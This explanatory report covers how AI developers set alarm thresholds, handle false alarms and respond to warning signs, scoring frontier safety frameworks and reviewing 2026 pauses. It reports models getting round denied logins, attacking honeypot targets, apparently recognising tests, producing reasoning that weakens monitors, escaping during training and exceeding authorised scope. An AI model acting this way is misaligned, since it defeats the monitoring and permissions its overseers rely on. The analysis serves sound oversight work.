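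Developers should keep some indicators out of training. OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra's training had finished. In one, the model meets a barrier such as a denied login. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra could not have been trained on that test, but a test also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of a model all fail 5% of the time. The developer runs 200 tests on each and releases the version with the fewest failures. On average, that version will show a failure rate of about 2.8%, although it is no better than the others. A fresh set of tests, kept by someone with no part in the choice, would give an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

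Assessors should also question unexplained improvements. In a honeypot test, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs and probably recognised the test. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI writes that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI also accepts that a zero rate does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

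The fall in serious flags may also reflect weaker detection, because OpenAI's monitor used written reasoning to identify misbehaviour and Astra's reasoning is less informative. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's, that alone would account for the fall from 73 flags to 34. An assessor can check this by measuring the monitor's detection rate on known cases of misbehaviour from each model. If it caught 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's, the rates corrected for missed cases would be 0.22% and 0.16%, and the improvement would shrink from 53% to about 30%.

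## Setting the alarm level and the response

To leave time for a response, an operator sets the alarm level short of the boundary by the distance the indicator can move between measurements and during the response.

### Working back from the boundary

In the recalibration example, the reviewers' workload was 0.60 of the level at which they miss deadlines. It was rising by 0.02 a week, and the response took 12 weeks. Suppose the company measures the workload every four weeks. In the worst case, one reading falls just below the alarm level, the next comes four weeks later, and the response takes another 12. The alarm level should therefore be

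1.00 − 0.02 × (4 + 12) = 0.68

If the boundary is also falling by 0.01 a week, the company needs a margin of 0.03 × 16 = 0.48. It has only 0.40, so it should already have acted.

For a quantity that doubles steadily, the buffer is a proportion of the critical level. If D is the doubling time, i the interval between tests and r the response time, the alarm belongs at

critical level × 2^(−(i + r)/D)

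With tests every three months and a two-month response, the results are:

| Doubling time | Growth in five months | Alarm level, as a share of the critical level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 4 months | 2.4 times | 42% |
| 89 days | 3.3 times | 30% |

(The last row counts five months as 153 days.)

These doubling times come from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. In its January 2026 figures, the doubling time was about seven months for the period since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) assumes a doubling time of four months when planning.

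Task length is only a proxy for risk. An agent that can complete a 40-hour task isn't necessarily four times as hard to control as one that can complete a 10-hour task, and nobody has established what task length would be critical. Operators can use the calculation to work out how large the buffer should be only after they have set a critical level by other means.

Using the wrong doubling time can remove the buffer. If a company sets its alarm at 61% of the critical level but the measured quantity doubles every four months, it grows from the alarm level to the critical level in 2.9 months, so a system that just passed one test could cross the critical level before the next.

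Measurement error requires a larger buffer. The upper limit of METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 3.5 times the estimate itself. To allow for an error that large, the company would have to lower a 42% alarm to 12%. It could offset part of this reduction by testing more often. At a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would let it raise the alarm from 42% to 59%, before any allowance for error.

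However, testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. With the same two-month response and four-month doubling time, that change would lower the appropriate alarm level from 42% to 25%. Anthropic's original policy also called for a "6x scaling buffer", but the company found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It had no method for confidently predicting such a buffer, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

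### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) applies the same idea to dangerous capabilities. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. "Early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to such a level. A model that crosses the "alert threshold" may reach the level before the next full assessment.

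That definition allows for the interval between tests but not for the time needed to respond. With a three-month interval and a four-month doubling time, it would put the alarm at 59% of the critical level, and a model just below the alarm at one test could be at the critical level by the next. Google DeepMind separately refers to a "safety buffer", without giving its size, and says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate.

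The interval between assessments also varies. The company carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and repeats it for later versions only if their new capabilities could undermine the earlier safety judgement. It also runs lighter checks during development. A schedule tied to releases becomes less useful if developers don't release their best systems. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected this to happen increasingly with systems that are good at coding or AI research.

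Google DeepMind sets no alert threshold for the level most directly concerned with loss of control, at which a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a tracked level, a category the company added in April for risks that may arise below the critical levels. Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a tracked level, but only critical levels have alert thresholds. Once a model reaches the tracked level, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk and adds safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable.

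Two critical levels for AI research also cover misalignment. A model reaches the first when people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Waiting for that evidence leaves less time to respond, as the calculations on detecting acceleration showed, so an alert threshold well below this level is especially important.

When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the model is still far away and the risk acceptable, the plan may be just to change the alert threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure change the threshold to avoid responding. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying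 on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. Publishing each threshold change and the reason for it would help outsiders tell whether the company was correcting a false alarm or avoiding a response.

### The cost of false alarms

A lower alarm level gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when danger is rare, as in the drone example. If one reading in 100 comes from a system approaching the boundary, an indicator that detects 90% of these readings and also sounds for 5% of the rest will sound 585 times in 10,000 readings. Only 90 of those alarms (15%) will be real.

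A company could wait for two indicators to agree before acting. The table shows the results, assuming that both indicators have the same error rates and that the correlation between their errors is the same for healthy systems and those in danger.

| When the alarm sounds | Dangerous cases detected, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator sounds | 90 | 495 | 15% |
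| Both sound, independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Both sound, correlation 0.2 | 83 | 119 | 41% |
| Both sound, correlation 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| Either sounds, independent errors | 99 | 965 | 9% |

Even a modest correlation between the errors of different indicators removes much of the benefit of combining them. Two monitors that read the same written reasoning would probably have correlated errors, because a model that hides its intentions from one may hide them from the other. Stop drills and a scan of past incidents have less in common, so their errors are probably less correlated.

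Requiring the same indicator to cross the alarm level at two tests in a row also reduces false alarms, but with tests every three months, it adds three months to the five already needed. At a four-month doubling time, the alarm level would have to drop from 42% of the critical level to 25%, where healthy systems are more likely to set it off.

Whether 15% is too low depends on the response. If the response always works, an alarm with a 15% chance of being real is worth acting on when the harm would cause more than about 6.5 times as much loss as the response. Removing an agent's access to payments for a day easily meets that condition. Halting a company's training for a month might not, unless the possible harm is very large.

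This favours a response in two stages. If one indicator raised an alarm, the company would take minor, reversible steps, such as reducing permissions and running more tests. It would pause training or withdraw the system only if a second, independent indicator also raised an alarm. In the example, the company would take the first-stage steps 585 times and the second-stage steps about 106 times. The second stage would still miss 19 of the 100 dangerous cases, so the company should keep the first-stage restrictions in place until somebody has explained the alarm.

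Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If the 5% false-alarm rate applied to independent weekly readings, a healthy system would have a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. Staff who have seen several false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

### How developers' frameworks score on monitoring

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined how firmly 12 developers had committed to measures of this kind. They scored each developer's framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest score any developer received on each criterion would reach 54%.

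They look for pairs of thresholds. When a measure of risk crosses one threshold, a measure of the safeguards has to meet another, and if it can't, the company should stop. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their risk thresholds. None scored higher than 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users get round them. The scores for monitoring varied more:

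| Commitment | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Test capabilities at set intervals | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 |
| Check that safeguards still work | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 6 |
| Look for new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 |

The scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the commitment may still be badly designed. For example, Anthropic gets full marks for testing at set intervals because it named an interval of six months, whether or not that is short enough.

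Even a precise threshold can trigger an alarm too late, as OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement shows. It requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, AI would make about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been met.

Commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short were weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% for such a policy, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. Measures against loss of control were among the least developed parts of the frameworks, with a median score of 6%.

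The assessment covers published documents, so a company could score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well while breaking its promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write one of the frameworks, the Emirati company G42's. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind predate the 2026 revisions of their frameworks.

### The case for and against fixed triggers

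A fixed trigger commits a developer or government to a response before anyone knows how costly it will be. In a March 2026 study, Field and colleagues asked researchers about "red lines" for automated AI research, meaning limits that should prompt a major response when crossed. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Of the 25, 11 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

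The participants were divided on red lines. One former researcher at a leading company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule may fit the danger badly, but everyone can see whether someone has broken it. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company has weakened its standards; phrases such as "may consider" give them nothing to check.

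Critics raised three difficulties. First, a forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger behind it. A 40-hour limit on task length, for example, is easy to check but only loosely related to control. Second, some participants thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Third, a trigger set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would do nothing. One participant expected any limit chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

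Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated AI research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. But reports don't oblige anyone to act, and they give no protection if readers respond too slowly.

The sample can't show how common these views are. Only 14% of those invited took part, the researchers did not choose them at random, and one author developed the categories alone. An AI model, Claude, helped classify participants' positions. The arguments are still useful, and they support combining the two approaches. A fixed trigger could require prompt disclosure and an outside review, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. The reviewers could then judge whether a pause is warranted.

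### Promised and actual responses

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the new version dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

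Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 revision) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some commitments apply only if competitors do the same. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

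Under the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, crossing a threshold no longer commits the company to stop. It has to publish its assessment of the risk, and its leaders decide what to do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says it had been easy to get the impression that the old policy was "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

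The table sorts developers' 2026 responses by whether an indicator (a test result or capability assessment) or an incident came first.

| Response | What came before it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic publishes a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | It was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research | Indicator |
| August: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking | Indicator |
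| August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | The Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| August: Anthropic reports halting outside hacking tests and pausing riskier training environments | Breaches by Claude models | Incident |
| September: OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape during training | Incident |
| September: OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indicator |
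| November: Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases of advanced models | A decision to raise its standards | Neither |

Some of these causes are uncertain. News agencies linked OpenAI's September pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India linked it to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The account of the cancelled release comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The August responses overlapped, so the Hugging Face attack may also have made OpenAI more cautious about Astra.

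The three indicators led to a report, limits on work with one model and a cancelled release, while the three incidents led to broader halts in training or testing. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers restrict a particular model in response to a test result and stop wider activity only after something has gone wrong. The earlier signs at OpenAI, including the June alert, did not lead to a comparable pause.

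Astra also shows how little time a warning can leave. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and placed Astra at that level on 1 September, 25 days later. The model may already have had the ability in August, in which case those 25 days were the time OpenAI took to decide, and the warning gave no lead time. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" at critical levels. It paused some work, strengthened its controls and began a limited release on 3 September. Whether this fulfilled the promise depends on how good the new controls were, which outsiders can't easily check.

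Anthropic's November decision to delay training its next model is the clearest case of acting before an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January, giving itself six more weeks for safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

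The pause is also some evidence about the argument for the February revision, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei described the delays as costly, but the company's shares rose on the news. One rise in the share price doesn't show that Anthropic could afford a longer pause, and a six-week delay is much shorter than an open-ended halt.

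Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. This wait doesn't depend on an alarm, so it applies even if every indicator fails. But it is less than a quarter of the two-month response in the first example. The company plans a broader framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

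A response also needs a rule for when it ends. OpenAI said it would resume the work it paused in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to its own judgement. A measurable rule could require 300 varied containment tests in a row without an escape. Under the assumptions of the 3/n rule for clean records, that would put the escape rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The company should set the number of tests before the pause begins, because each week of delay makes a lower number more tempting.
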